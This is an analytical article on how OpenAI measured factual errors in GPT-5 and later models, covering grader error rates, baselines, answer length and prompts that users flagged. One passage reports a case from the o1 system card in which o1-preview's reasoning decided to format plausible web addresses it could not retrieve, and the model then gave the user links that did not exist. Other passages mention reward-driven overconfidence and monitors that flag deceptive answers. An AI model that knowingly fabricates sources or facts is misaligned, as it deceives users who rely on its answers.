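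OpenAI also doesn't give the number of prompts or claims in each test, or any numerical confidence intervals for the rates. The number of claims matters because errors are now rare. If a test finds a 1% error rate, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8% with 1,000 claims, and from about 0.8% to 1.2% with 10,000. Errors cluster within answers, so the real intervals would be wider. Elsewhere in the same document, OpenAI reports a 95% interval for a comparison by safety testers and comments on the statistical significance of other results.

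OpenAI titled both charts "Average Hallucination Rate" but did not explain whether it averaged each answer's rate or pooled all claims. It also did not publish an estimate of the grader's recall, the share of false claims that the grader catches.

### How grader mistakes change the size of a reduction

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic of an imperfect grader in terms of accuracy. In terms of error rates, their formula becomes:

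reported rate = *c* × *t* + *w* × (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the true error rate, *c* is the share of false claims the grader catches, and *w* is the share of true claims it wrongly flags. Suppose *c* is 80% and *w* is 0.5%. A model with a true rate of 1% has a reported rate of 0.8% + 0.495%, or about 1.3%. A model with a true rate of 5% has a reported rate of 4% + 0.475%, or about 4.5%. The second model's true rate is five times the first's, but its reported rate is only about 3.5 times as high.

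False alarms shrink the ratio between the two models' error rates because they add almost the same amount to both, which raises the lower rate proportionally more. In this example, about 38% of the better model's reported errors are false alarms, compared with 11% of the worse model's. Missed errors don't affect the ratio if the grader misses the same share of each model's errors, but they can change it greatly if the shares differ.

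| Grader's behaviour | Newer model, true rate 1% | Older model, true rate 5% | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80% of false claims, no false alarms | 0.8% | 4.0% | 5-fold |
| Catches 80% of false claims, flags 0.5% of true ones | 1.3% | 4.5% | 3.5-fold |
| Catches 40% of the newer model's false claims and 80% of the older model's, no false alarms | 0.4% | 4.0% | 10-fold |
| The same catch rates, flags 0.5% of true claims | 0.9% | 4.5% | 5-fold |

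In the last row the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out, and the reported ratio is right although both rates are wrong.

OpenAI's published rates limit how often its grader, o3, could have flagged true claims as false. With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking's reported rate on LongFact-Concepts was 0.7%, so if o3 flagged false claims at least as often as true ones, it flagged at most about 0.7% of the true claims in those answers. Even so few false alarms could have a large effect on the ratio between models. o3's own answers to the same prompts had a reported rate of 4.5%, 6.4 times as high. If the grader caught 80% of errors and raised no false alarms, the true rates would be about 0.9% and 5.6%, and the ratio would still be 6.4. If it also flagged 0.5% of true claims, the true rates would be about 0.25% and 5.0%, a 20-fold gap.

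The difference in percentage points is much more stable, at about 4.8 points in both cases, because subtracting one rate from the other removes the false alarms. For rates this close to zero, "about 4 to 5 points lower" is a more reliable description than "over 5 times fewer".

### How reliable are automatic claim checkers?

Published tests of automatic checkers suggest that a catch rate of 80% may be optimistic. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often checkers accepted claims that the reference labels marked unsupported. The claims came from long answers in FaStFact-Bench, which has human labels, and in the data behind a checker called VeriFastScore.

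| Checker | Unsupported claims accepted, VeriFastScore data | Unsupported claims accepted, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 74% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 69% | 42% |
| SAFE | 64% | 66% |
| FActScore | 57% | 47% |
| VeriScore | 55% | 50% |
| EAVer, using Qwen3-8B | 42% | 36% |

EAVer is the researchers' own system, so its lead needs independent confirmation. Even EAVer accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. The test is harsher than OpenAI's in one respect, because an unsupported claim may be true or impossible to settle, whereas o3 had to find a contradiction. None of these checkers used o3 with a live browser, a setup that may perform better.

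In the audit by Amatya and colleagues, two of its authors labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84%. Where the two labellers agreed with each other, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. It therefore wrongly rejected many supported claims and accepted few unsupported ones, whereas Zheng and colleagues found that it accepted half or more of the unsupported claims. The studies used different answers and labels, so a checker's accuracy on one set of claims is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

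OpenAI counted a claim as false only if o3 found a contradiction. This should prevent many of VeriScore's false alarms, because VeriScore also rejects claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. Checking claims against the open web should also reduce false alarms. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers. OpenAI's FActScore hallucination rates would probably have been higher for every model with the original Wikipedia check.

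In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to check answers to 160 cardiology questions against European guidelines. They reviewed all 606 claims it rejected and found that only 284 were real hallucinations, while 235 were the checker's own mistakes. The rest were mismatches with other sources or other versions of a guideline.

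A single run of the checker caught only 36% to 41% of the genuine errors, while three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. A second model that judged 906 of the same decisions agreed with the first on 74%. Yet when an expert reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the verdicts, the estimated error rate among accepted claims was only 3.2%, because errors were rare to begin with. o3 is a much stronger model, but OpenAI doesn't report whether it ran the grader more than once.

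Niwa and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model more similar to o3, as a grader. They scored its verdicts by averaging performance over supported, refuted and undecided claims, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-5.1 scored 0.77 when it had the passage that settled the claim, 0.70 when it had to find the evidence among up to ten pages, and 0.55 with no evidence. Much of the difficulty is therefore in finding and reading the right source, which o3 had to do itself within three searches.

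Niwa and colleagues also tested two features of OpenAI's setup. OpenAI showed o3 the whole response with each batch, which the contradiction rule requires. Adding the question and response made the four smaller open models much worse. One went from accepting 54% of claims to accepting 93%, apparently because it treated the surrounding answer as evidence. GPT-5.1's score with up to ten pages fell only from 0.71 to 0.69, so the effect on o3 was probably small. OpenAI's instructions also don't give a date on which a claim must be true. Nearly half of the Japanese questions had answers that could change over time, but stating the date made no significant difference to GPT-5.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5.

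All six models in that study were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary claims. Sonnet 5 was right on 67% of the main claims and 77% of the supplementary ones, while GPT-5.1 was right on 71% and 75%. Main claims are a minority in long answers, so a grader can have high overall accuracy and still do worse on the statements readers care about most.

### Could o3 judge itself and its successors fairly?

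When o3 grades its own answers, it may repeat the errors it made when writing them. If it learned a wrong date in training, it may accept weak evidence for that date when it checks. The web searches reduce this risk but don't remove it, since o3 chooses the queries and interprets the results. Such leniency would make o3's measured error rates too low, and the reduction OpenAI reported would then be too small.

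A bigger problem for OpenAI's claim is that o3 may miss a larger share of GPT-5's errors than of its own. A better model avoids mistakes that are easy to check, so its remaining mistakes may be harder to refute. With browsing on, GPT-5 may also copy an error from a web page that o3 later finds and accepts as evidence.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, showed that a grader can be much more accurate on one model's answers than on another's. He tested graders on answers to exam questions by two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 when grading Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 when grading Qwen's. Mistral Large, from another company, showed a similar gap (0.09 against 0.38), so the cause is unlikely to be that Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 share a developer.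 On mathematics the gaps were smaller and might have been chance. In one comparison, correcting both models' scores with a single estimate of the grader's accuracy gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

Fiedler's graders judged exam answers and were sometimes barely better than chance, so reversals on that scale are unlikely with o3 as the grader. Only an extreme grader bias could erase OpenAI's reduction. On LongFact-Concepts with browsing on, if o3 caught 80% of its own false claims and never marked a true claim as false, it would have to catch only about 12% of gpt-5-thinking's false claims for the two true rates to be equal. With OpenAI's other grader, the reduction on production prompts was smaller but still large. The evidence supports a real improvement over o3 on these prompts, but the exact multiple depends on grader error rates that OpenAI hasn't published.

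Researchers can measure those error rates. Lee and colleagues recommend having people label a sample of claims, estimating how often the grader is wrong in each direction, and correcting the reported rate. Fiedler adds that researchers should check the grader separately on each model they compare. The sample has to be large when error rates are near 1%. Estimating a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 4,800 true claims. Niwa and colleagues paid about $7.50 per claim for three professional annotators. At that price, labeling 4,800 claims would cost about $36,000 for each model.

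## How much of the reduction depends on the model chosen for comparison?

On the LongFact prompts, the whole reduction depends on the comparison model. Without web search, gpt-5-thinking made about a fifth as many errors as o3 but slightly more than GPT-4o, the older, non-reasoning model that had been ChatGPT's default. On production prompts the choice hardly matters, because o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same error rates.

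The table shows how far gpt-5-thinking's error rate lies above or below each older model's, calculated from the rates in OpenAI's system card.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts, browsing off | 81% lower | 22% higher |
| LongFact-Objects, browsing off | 82% lower | 27% higher |
| FActScore, browsing off | 85% lower | 34% lower |
| SimpleQA, no web, wrong answers | 13% lower | 23% lower |
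| Production prompts, browsing on, wrong claims | 65% lower | 65% lower |
| Production prompts, browsing on, answers with a major error | 78% lower | 77% lower |

### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as baselines

The fairest reading of the "22% higher" and "27% higher" results on LongFact is a tie. The gaps are only 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, and OpenAI's two documents from launch day give figures for gpt-5-thinking that differ by almost as much. At such low rates, the grader's false alarms could also account for a large share of both models' reported errors.

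Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.1 gives a similar result. On the OpenAI developer page, GPT-5 again had slightly higher hallucination rates on the two LongFact sets, but its rate on biographies was 58% lower.

Averaged over all three sets, GPT-4o's hallucination rate is 2.5% and gpt-5-thinking's is 2.1%, a reduction of 18%. Nearly all of that reduction comes from biographies. With GPT-4.1 as the baseline and the developer page's figures, the reduction is 41%.

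A model that ties with GPT-4o on LongFact could still be an improvement. GPT-4o may have written vaguer answers, and a model that gives more detail at the same error rate is more useful. OpenAI published no claim counts for these prompts, so nobody outside the company can check whether GPT-4o's answers were vaguer.

For gpt-5-main, the comparison with GPT-4o matters most, since OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the model that answers most questions in ChatGPT. Its error rate was 23% higher than GPT-4o's on biographies without search, but 26% lower on production prompts with search.

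A *Nature* article excerpted by Human Progress reported that GPT-5 and o3, when offline, both did worse than GPT-4o on LongFact's questions about people and places. It also described a test by Akari Asai of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, in which GPT-5 wrote literature reviews without internet access. GPT-5 fabricated or muddled half as many citations as GPT-4o but still got 39% wrong. That is a large offline gain over GPT-4o, though on a task where errors were far more common than on LongFact.

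Search probably explains part of the difference between the LongFact and production results, because most of o3's errors on biographies disappeared when it could search. But the two tests also used different prompts and grading. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4o's LongFact rates with search, or any model's production rates without it, so the effect of search can't be separated from the effect of the prompts.

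### The rise in errors before GPT-5

When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, it reported higher hallucination rates for them than for the older reasoning model o1. The system card for the two models (OpenAI, 2025) gives rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about people. TechSpot also reports 14.8% for o3-mini, a small reasoning model that came before o4-mini.

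The card also gives each model's accuracy, which makes the change easier to interpret. The last column below is 100% minus the accuracy and hallucination rates, assuming both are shares of all questions. The card's SimpleQA figures fit that assumption, since o3's two rates there add up to exactly 100%.

| PersonQA | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
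| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

For every 100 questions, o3 answered about 29 more than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. Much of the rise in wrong answers therefore seems to come from o3 attempting more questions rather than knowing less. This doesn't hold for o4-mini, which gave fewer correct answers than o1 and three times as many wrong ones. OpenAI said it expected this of a smaller model, which knows less about the world.

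The share of wrong answers rose less on SimpleQA, from 44% for o1 to 51% for o3. The August system card gives 46% for o3 on the same test, so OpenAI may have compared GPT-5 with a later, slightly better version of o3 than the one it launched in April.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the increase on PersonQA from 16% to 33% deserved dozens of headlines, and noted that OpenAI had, as far as he could tell, shared no further details of the test. His caution is reasonable for a single private test of short questions. The LongFact and FActScore results in August made the case against o3 much stronger, because o3 did far worse than GPT-4o on public prompts that ask for long answers.

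OpenAI's first reasoning models had not shown this pattern. In its September 2024 o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) counted incorrect statements in answers to open-ended requests such as "write a bio", with the answers checked against Wikipedia. GPT-4o averaged 0.82 incorrect statements per answer and o1-preview, the early version of o1, averaged 0.78. The smaller o1-mini averaged 0.93, against 1.23 for GPT-4o-mini. These counts depend on how much each model wrote, which OpenAI didn't report. OpenAI also reported anecdotal feedback that the o1 models hallucinated more than their predecessors, contrary to its own tests.

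GPT-4o's hallucination rate was not low on every test. In the o1 card, it answered 61% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly, compared with 44% for o1-preview. The newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives GPT-4o a hallucination rate of 52% on PersonQA, higher than o3's 33%. But the same article puts o1 at 20%, not the 16% reported elsewhere, so PersonQA rates from different dates can't be safely compared. GPT-4o did better than o3 only on long answers written without search, where a model can choose which facts to include.

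### Why did reasoning models make more errors?

OpenAI gave a partial explanation in April, saying that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and so makes both more accurate and more inaccurate ones. It said more research was needed to understand the cause.

This fits the production prompts well. OpenAI's figures imply that o3 made about 8.8 claims per answer and GPT-4o about 7.8, with nearly identical error rates of 12.7% and 12.9%. But extra claims raise an error rate only if they are less reliable than the rest. On biographies without search, o3's error rate was more than four times GPT-4o's. Length alone is unlikely to explain that gap, because GPT-4o's error rate less than doubled when Zhao and colleagues made its biographies about five times as long. o3 probably included many details in its biographies that it could not reproduce reliably.

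Chen and colleagues suggest that hallucination rose because developers apply reinforcement learning to reasoning models mainly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and neglect factual accuracy. They cite DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which made more errors than comparable models without reasoning. They then trained a reasoning model with a reward for true claims, detail and relevance. Its average hallucination rate fell by 23.1 points while its answers contained 23% more correct facts, so reasoning and accuracy are compatible when training rewards both. The experiment doesn't prove that training on mathematics caused the original rise. That explanation is also hard to reconcile with o1, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning too, yet whose PersonQA hallucination rate was half of o3's.

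OpenAI's argument that tests encourage guessing offers another explanation. In its GPT-5 launch post, OpenAI also suggests that reasoning models may learn in training to be overconfident about uncertain answers because confidence earns a higher reward. The low abstention rates of o3 and o4-mini on SimpleQA are consistent with this. But GPT-4o also attempted almost every SimpleQA question, so an incentive common to all these models can't by itself explain why o3 did so much worse on biographies.

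The o1 card contains an example of such guessing. OpenAI used a program to monitor o1-preview's reasoning and answers on about 100,000 synthetic prompts. The program flagged 389 answers as hallucinations where the reasoning contained evidence that the answer was wrong. Most involved requests for references that the model couldn't look up. When a user wanted more sources for brownie recipes, the reasoning included a note that the model could not retrieve real web addresses and should format plausible ones, and the answer listed recipes and links that did not exist.

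This example suggests another possible cause, which OpenAI doesn't discuss. OpenAI built o3 and o4-mini to use web search and other tools while reasoning. A model that has learned to look details up may keep giving as much detail when tested without search. That would explain why search helped o3 so much on biographies, but no published experiment has tested this explanation on o3.

### Could shorter answers explain the fall in errors?

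Shorter answers have fewer opportunities for error, and the GPT-5 models wrote slightly shorter answers than the models they replaced. The table converts OpenAI's production figures into claims per answer, assuming that its error rates are calculated over all claims pooled together.

| Production prompts, browsing on | All claims | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 8.8 | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 7.2 | 0.34 |
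| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 6.8 | 1.01 |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 5.9 | 0.63 |

Randomly deleting claims from o3's answers to shorten them to 7.5 claims would cut the number of wrong claims from 1.12 to about 0.96, or 15%, and leave the error rate at 12.7%. gpt-5-thinking made 70% fewer wrong claims than o3. Shorter answers also tend to have lower error rates. If the rate changed with length as it did in Zhao and colleagues' biographies, making o3's answers 15% shorter would lower its error rate by about 5%, from 12.7% to about 12.0%. gpt-5-thinking's rate was 4.5%.

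Deleting claims selectively could explain much more of the reduction. Turning o3's average answer into gpt-5-thinking's would mean removing about 0.8 wrong claims and 0.5 correct ones. About 61% of the removed claims would be wrong, compared with 13% of o3's claims overall. The averages can't rule out that gpt-5-thinking achieves its reduction this way. Omitting wrong claims this selectively would still be an improvement for readers, though they would lose about half a correct claim per answer.

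GPT-4o is the better baseline for testing whether shorter answers explain the reduction in wrong claims. gpt-5-thinking made 0.4 more correct claims and 0.67 fewer wrong ones per answer than GPT-4o, in answers of nearly the same size, so brevity can't account for the difference.

Shortening accounts for more of gpt-5-main's improvement. Its average answer has 0.9 fewer correct claims and 0.4 fewer wrong ones than GPT-4o's. Removing the same number of claims at random would produce over two fifths of the fall in wrong claims per answer. The rest comes from a drop in the error rate from 12.9% to 9.6%, though a model can also lower its error rate by avoiding harder details.

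The same arithmetic isn't possible for LongFact and FActScore without claim counts. Developers can set GPT-5's "verbosity" to low, medium or high in the API, and OpenAI doesn't say which setting it used for these tests. OpenAI does say that GPT-5 outperforms o3 with 50–80% fewer output tokens (the pieces of text a model produces), but that figure covers tasks such as coding and scientific problems. It also probably includes the reasoning that comes before an answer, so it doesn't establish how long GPT-5's answers were on these tests.

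### Is o3 a fair baseline?

Comparing gpt-5-thinking with o3 makes sense because both models reason before they answer, and ChatGPT users who had been choosing o3 for hard questions got gpt-5-thinking in its place. GPT-4.1 can't substitute for either on difficult problems. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4.1 solved 46% of the problems without tools, o3 solved 89% and GPT-5 solved 95%. Customers who need that ability had been accepting o3's error rates, so the fivefold reduction is the relevant figure for them. They also benefit from the tie with GPT-4o on LongFact, which means that stronger reasoning no longer comes with more false statements.

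One argument against using o3 as the baseline is that people who had never chosen a model in ChatGPT were switching from GPT-4o. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 there on the same day and became the default for all signed-in users. A comparison with o3 is therefore of little help to people who had been using GPT-4o. On public prompts without search, they may see no change, or a slight decline if gpt-5-main replies. The fivefold claim also gives OpenAI credit for undoing a problem that appeared in its own previous generation of reasoning models.

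OpenAI's launch post used GPT-4o as a baseline for one claim, a 45% reduction in answers with a factual error on production prompts. For the long-form benchmarks, it compared GPT-5 only with o3. "Over 5 times fewer factual errors" is accurate as a comparison of those two reasoning models, but it doesn't show that GPT-5 makes a fifth as many errors as ChatGPT's earlier models in general. The production figures are a better guide for someone moving from GPT-4o.

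OpenAI published no LongFact or FActScore rates for o1 or GPT-4.5. The reasoning model o1 had half of o3's error rate on PersonQA. GPT-4.5 had the lowest PersonQA error rate in the newsletter's comparison, at 19%, and answered 78% of the questions correctly. Rates for either model could have shown whether GPT-5 improved on the most accurate of its predecessors or only on the most recent.

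## Did OpenAI report further reductions after GPT-5?

OpenAI reported fewer factual errors for most of the main models it released in the year after GPT-5, but the reductions were usually much smaller than the fivefold drop from o3 to GPT-5. The system cards for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 include no LongFact or FActScore results. OpenAI instead measured errors on ordinary ChatGPT requests at first, and later mostly on conversations in which users had reported a factual error.

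These cards therefore can't show whether later models improved on GPT-5's error rates of about 1% with browsing on, or 3.7% on biographies without browsing. OpenAI didn't explain the switch. One likely reason is that the old tests could show little further progress, since the grader's false alarms could account for much of a 1% error rate. In the same cards, OpenAI gave a similar reason for replacing some older safety tests, calling them "relatively saturated".

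The table lists the main comparisons up to July 2026. All percentages are relative reductions.

| New model | Baseline | Prompts | Wrong claims | Answers with an error | Search and reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5.1 Thinking | ChatGPT requests | about 47% fewer, with search | 30% fewer with search, 5.5% fewer without | Each model at its own maximum effort |
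| GPT-5.4, early 2026 | GPT-5.2 | User-flagged | 33% fewer | 18% fewer | Not stated beside the figures |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | 23% fewer | 3% fewer | Not stated in the text |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Medicine, law and finance | 52.5% fewer | Chart only | Search not stated; ChatGPT runs the model at low effort |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | User-flagged | 37.3% fewer | Chart only | As above |
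| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | Not reported | "Slightly fewer" | Search not stated; card shows results across effort levels |

### The 30% reduction for GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), reported that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking on a set of de-identified ChatGPT requests. Other models checked the answers for errors, and OpenAI warned that these checkers also make mistakes.

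The 30% applies only to answers written with web search. In the appendix, OpenAI lists the share of error-free answers with and without web search. The error rates below are 100% minus those shares.

| Answers with errors | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | Gap | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With search | 8.8% | 6.1% | 2.7 points | 31% |
| Without search | 12.7% | 12.0% | 0.7 points | 5.5% |

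A company that uses GPT-5.2 through the API without search would therefore see almost no change. The 0.7-point gap could even be due to chance. If the two models had answered separate samples, each sample would need about 17,000 answers for a gap that small to be statistically significant at the 95% level. Running both models on the same requests would lower that number, but OpenAI didn't publish how many requests it used.

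The two models also ran at different reasoning efforts because OpenAI set each to the maximum available in the API, which was "high" for GPT-5.1 and a new, longer setting called "xhigh" for GPT-5.2. Some of the 30% may therefore come from giving GPT-5.2 more time to search and check its sources. A comparison with both models at "high" would separate this effect from the change of model, but OpenAI didn't publish one. Ordinary ChatGPT answers probably run at lower effort than either model did in this test.

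### A more cautious account on the same day

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with the launch post, described GPT-5.2 Thinking as performing "on par with" its predecessors "(or slightly better)". As in August, OpenAI tested the model on production prompts and reported the share of wrong claims and the share of answers with at least one major error.

It showed the rates in charts. Marina Lyubimova, in an article for the website AIgazine, gave these readings:

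| GPT-5.2 system card | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Lyubimova doesn't say whether the models could browse, but the launch post suggests that they could. Its error rate for GPT-5.1 with search is 8.8%, the same as Lyubimova's, and its rate for GPT-5.2 is 6.1%, close to Lyubimova's 5.8%. The similar rates also suggest that the launch post's "answers without errors" could still contain minor errors, as was true of OpenAI's wording for GPT-5 in August.

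If these readings are right, GPT-5.1 made more errors than GPT-5, and half of GPT-5.2's 3-point improvement in answers with a major error only reversed that increase. Relative to GPT-5, GPT-5.2 reduced answers with a major error by 21% and wrong claims by 27%. This makes OpenAI's two descriptions easier to reconcile, because the launch post compares GPT-5.2 only with GPT-5.1, which gives the larger reduction, while the card compares it with all its predecessors.

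GPT-5.1's rise in errors received little attention when the model came out in November 2025. The Day After AI's *ChatGPT 5.1 vs Rivals* (2025) noted that most published figures were still for GPT-5.

The December rates also can't be compared directly with the August ones. In August, OpenAI reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims on production prompts were wrong and that 4.8% of its answers had a major error. In December, it reported rates of 1.1% and 7.3% for the same model. The first rate fell by about three quarters while the second rose by about half, which suggests a change in the prompts or the grading.

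The grader probably counted many more claims per answer in December than in August. In August, an average answer had about 7.5 claims, 0.34 of them wrong. At that length, December's 1.1% rate would give only 0.08 wrong claims per answer, so almost every wrong claim would have to be a major error in a different answer. If the relation between wrong claims and major errors had stayed the same, the December answers would have had about 47 claims each. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with GPT-5's published 4.5% gives an 82% reduction, but most of it comes from the change in the test.

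OpenAI also used a model to pick out requests on five subjects: business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong on each subject, about what one would expect given the average of 0.8% across all requests.

GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 on the test with missing chart images. It answered anyway 54% of the time, and 89% when the prompt demanded a strict format such as a single number. GPT-5.1 did so about 34% of the time in both cases, and OpenAI's August figure for GPT-5 was 9%. OpenAI attributed part of the rise to the model putting formatting instructions ahead of abstaining. But in real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's monitor flagged 1.6% of GPT-5.2's answers as deceptive, a category that includes invented facts and citations, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1.

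### Why OpenAI turned to flagged conversations

OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 on prompts from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its answers 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI used similar prompts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and said in both models' cards that these prompts were "not a representative slice" of ChatGPT traffic.

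Testing on prompts that users reported for errors makes improvements easier to detect. When a model makes few mistakes on ordinary requests, a test on those requests needs a very large sample to detect an improvement, while a set of known failures contains far more errors to count. The prompts also come from cases that bothered users enough to report them.

Selecting prompts this way can also favour the newer model. Suppose two models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong, and 5 of those questions are the same for both. Users of the older model flag its 10 errors, and the developer tests both models on those 10 questions. If the older model repeats its mistakes, it gets all 10 wrong and the newer model gets 5 wrong. The newer model then appears to make 50% fewer errors, although the two are equally accurate on the full 100 questions.

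The size of this effect depends on how many of the flagged conversations came from the baseline model, and OpenAI says only that they came from users of its "prior models". A set that also included the newer model's errors would be fairer, but OpenAI could not have collected one before launch. The reductions on flagged prompts are therefore best read as progress on known failures, and probably overstate the improvement on ordinary requests.

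### GPT-5.5: better claims, almost the same answers

The two ways of counting errors differ most in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). On flagged conversations, OpenAI found that GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's, but that its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI explained that GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per answer.

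Taken literally, the 23% figure means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%. This is possible only if at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, since a higher share would put GPT-5.5 above 100%. If GPT-5.4 had been right 75% of the time, GPT-5.5 would have been right 92% of the time, and the error rate would have fallen by more than two thirds. OpenAI more likely meant that wrong claims were 23% less common, since it described GPT-5.4's improvement as a reduction in wrong claims.

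On that reading, a moderate increase in answer length is enough to produce the contrast. The example below assumes that 10% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong, that each answer had ten claims, and that errors occurred independently. OpenAI did not state any of these numbers in words.

| | Claims per answer | Wrong claims | Answers with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 10% | 65% |
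| GPT-5.5, same length | 10 | 7.7% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5, a quarter more claims | 12.5 | 7.7% | 63% |

If answers had stayed the same length, the lower error rate per claim would have cut the share of answers with an error by 15%. With a quarter more claims per answer, the reduction is only 3%, because each extra claim could also be wrong. The average number of wrong claims per answer falls only slightly, from 1.0 to 0.96, while the number of correct claims rises from 9 to about 11.5.

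This helps readers who want as much correct information as possible, because they get more of it with about the same number of errors. It does almost nothing for someone who needs an answer with no mistakes, such as a lawyer who will file it.

Very long answers could also produce such a gap without any change in length. If nearly every answer already contains an error, making each claim more reliable still leaves an error in nearly all of them. If 10% of GPT-5.4's claims were wrong, though, this would take about 40 claims per answer, and more than 98% of its answers would contain an error. OpenAI's explanation is simpler. For GPT-5.4, the gap between 33% and 18% doesn't require a change in length, since answers with 15 claims and a 10% error rate would produce roughly that result.

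In a separate test described in the GPT-5.5 card, however, OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last answer in a sample of representative ChatGPT conversations, and its monitor flagged fabricated facts more often than for GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, possibly affecting one model more than the other. It later wrote in the GPT-5.6 card that the judge for this category has low precision, so the result is weak evidence of a real increase.

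### GPT-5.5 Instant on hard prompts

GPT-5.5 Instant, the successor to GPT-5.3 Instant, became ChatGPT's default model in May 2026. At launch, OpenAI reported that it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on high-stakes prompts in medicine, law and finance, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on conversations that users had flagged. Both figures are taken from Claimer's *Public evidence library*, a website that collects claims with their sources.

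OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets of prompts: a primary set of ChatGPT requests that call for many facts, the flagged conversations, and the high-stakes prompts. OpenAI reported significant improvements on all three, particularly the high-stakes set. Neither of the launch figures that Claimer records comes from the primary set, which is probably the closest of the three to everyday use.

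Both figures are also based on claims, and GPT-5.5 Instant appears to write longer answers than its predecessor. Its average answer was 11% longer on HealthBench and 21% longer on the version of that test for clinicians. If its answers grew similarly on the factuality prompts, the share of answers with an error would have fallen by less than the share of wrong claims. OpenAI measured both shares and put them in a chart.

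OpenAI warned that these tests don't measure how often the model is wrong in everyday use. The high-stakes figure also isn't comparable with GPT-5.2's rates of under 1% on law and finance, because OpenAI chose those earlier requests by subject and the new ones for their difficulty.

### GPT-5.6 and the return of shorter answers

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) replaced the share of wrong claims on flagged conversations with two other measures: the share of answers with any error and the share that repeat the specific error a user had flagged. Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, made "slightly fewer" errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI also found that its larger models tended to be more accurate.

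The second measure is much easier to improve, because a model that replaces one wrong date with another no longer repeats the flagged error, even though its answer is still wrong. The contrast between "significantly" and "slightly" suggests that many of Sol's answers that avoided the old error contained another one.

Even the slight improvement may be partly due to shorter answers. On HealthBench, Sol's answers were 24% shorter than GPT-5.5's. In the example above, cutting the longer GPT-5.5 answers by that much would lower the share with an error from 63% to about 53%, even if individual claims were no more reliable. Separating the effect of shorter answers from that of better accuracy would require a claim-level error rate.

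In August, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT to give shorter and more direct answers. Van Weelie (2026) reported in *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* that, in OpenAI's own evaluation, answers with an error were about 68% less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. This is the largest reduction in answers with errors after GPT-5, but it compares a flagship with a model that OpenAI runs at low effort. The figure shows what people who had been using GPT-5.5 Instant would gain from Sol. It doesn't describe the experience of free users, who moved to the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna at the same time.

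### GPT-6 and a step back

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and the smaller GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* calls Astra's factuality performance "state-of-the-art" and says OpenAI trained the two smaller models with similar methods.

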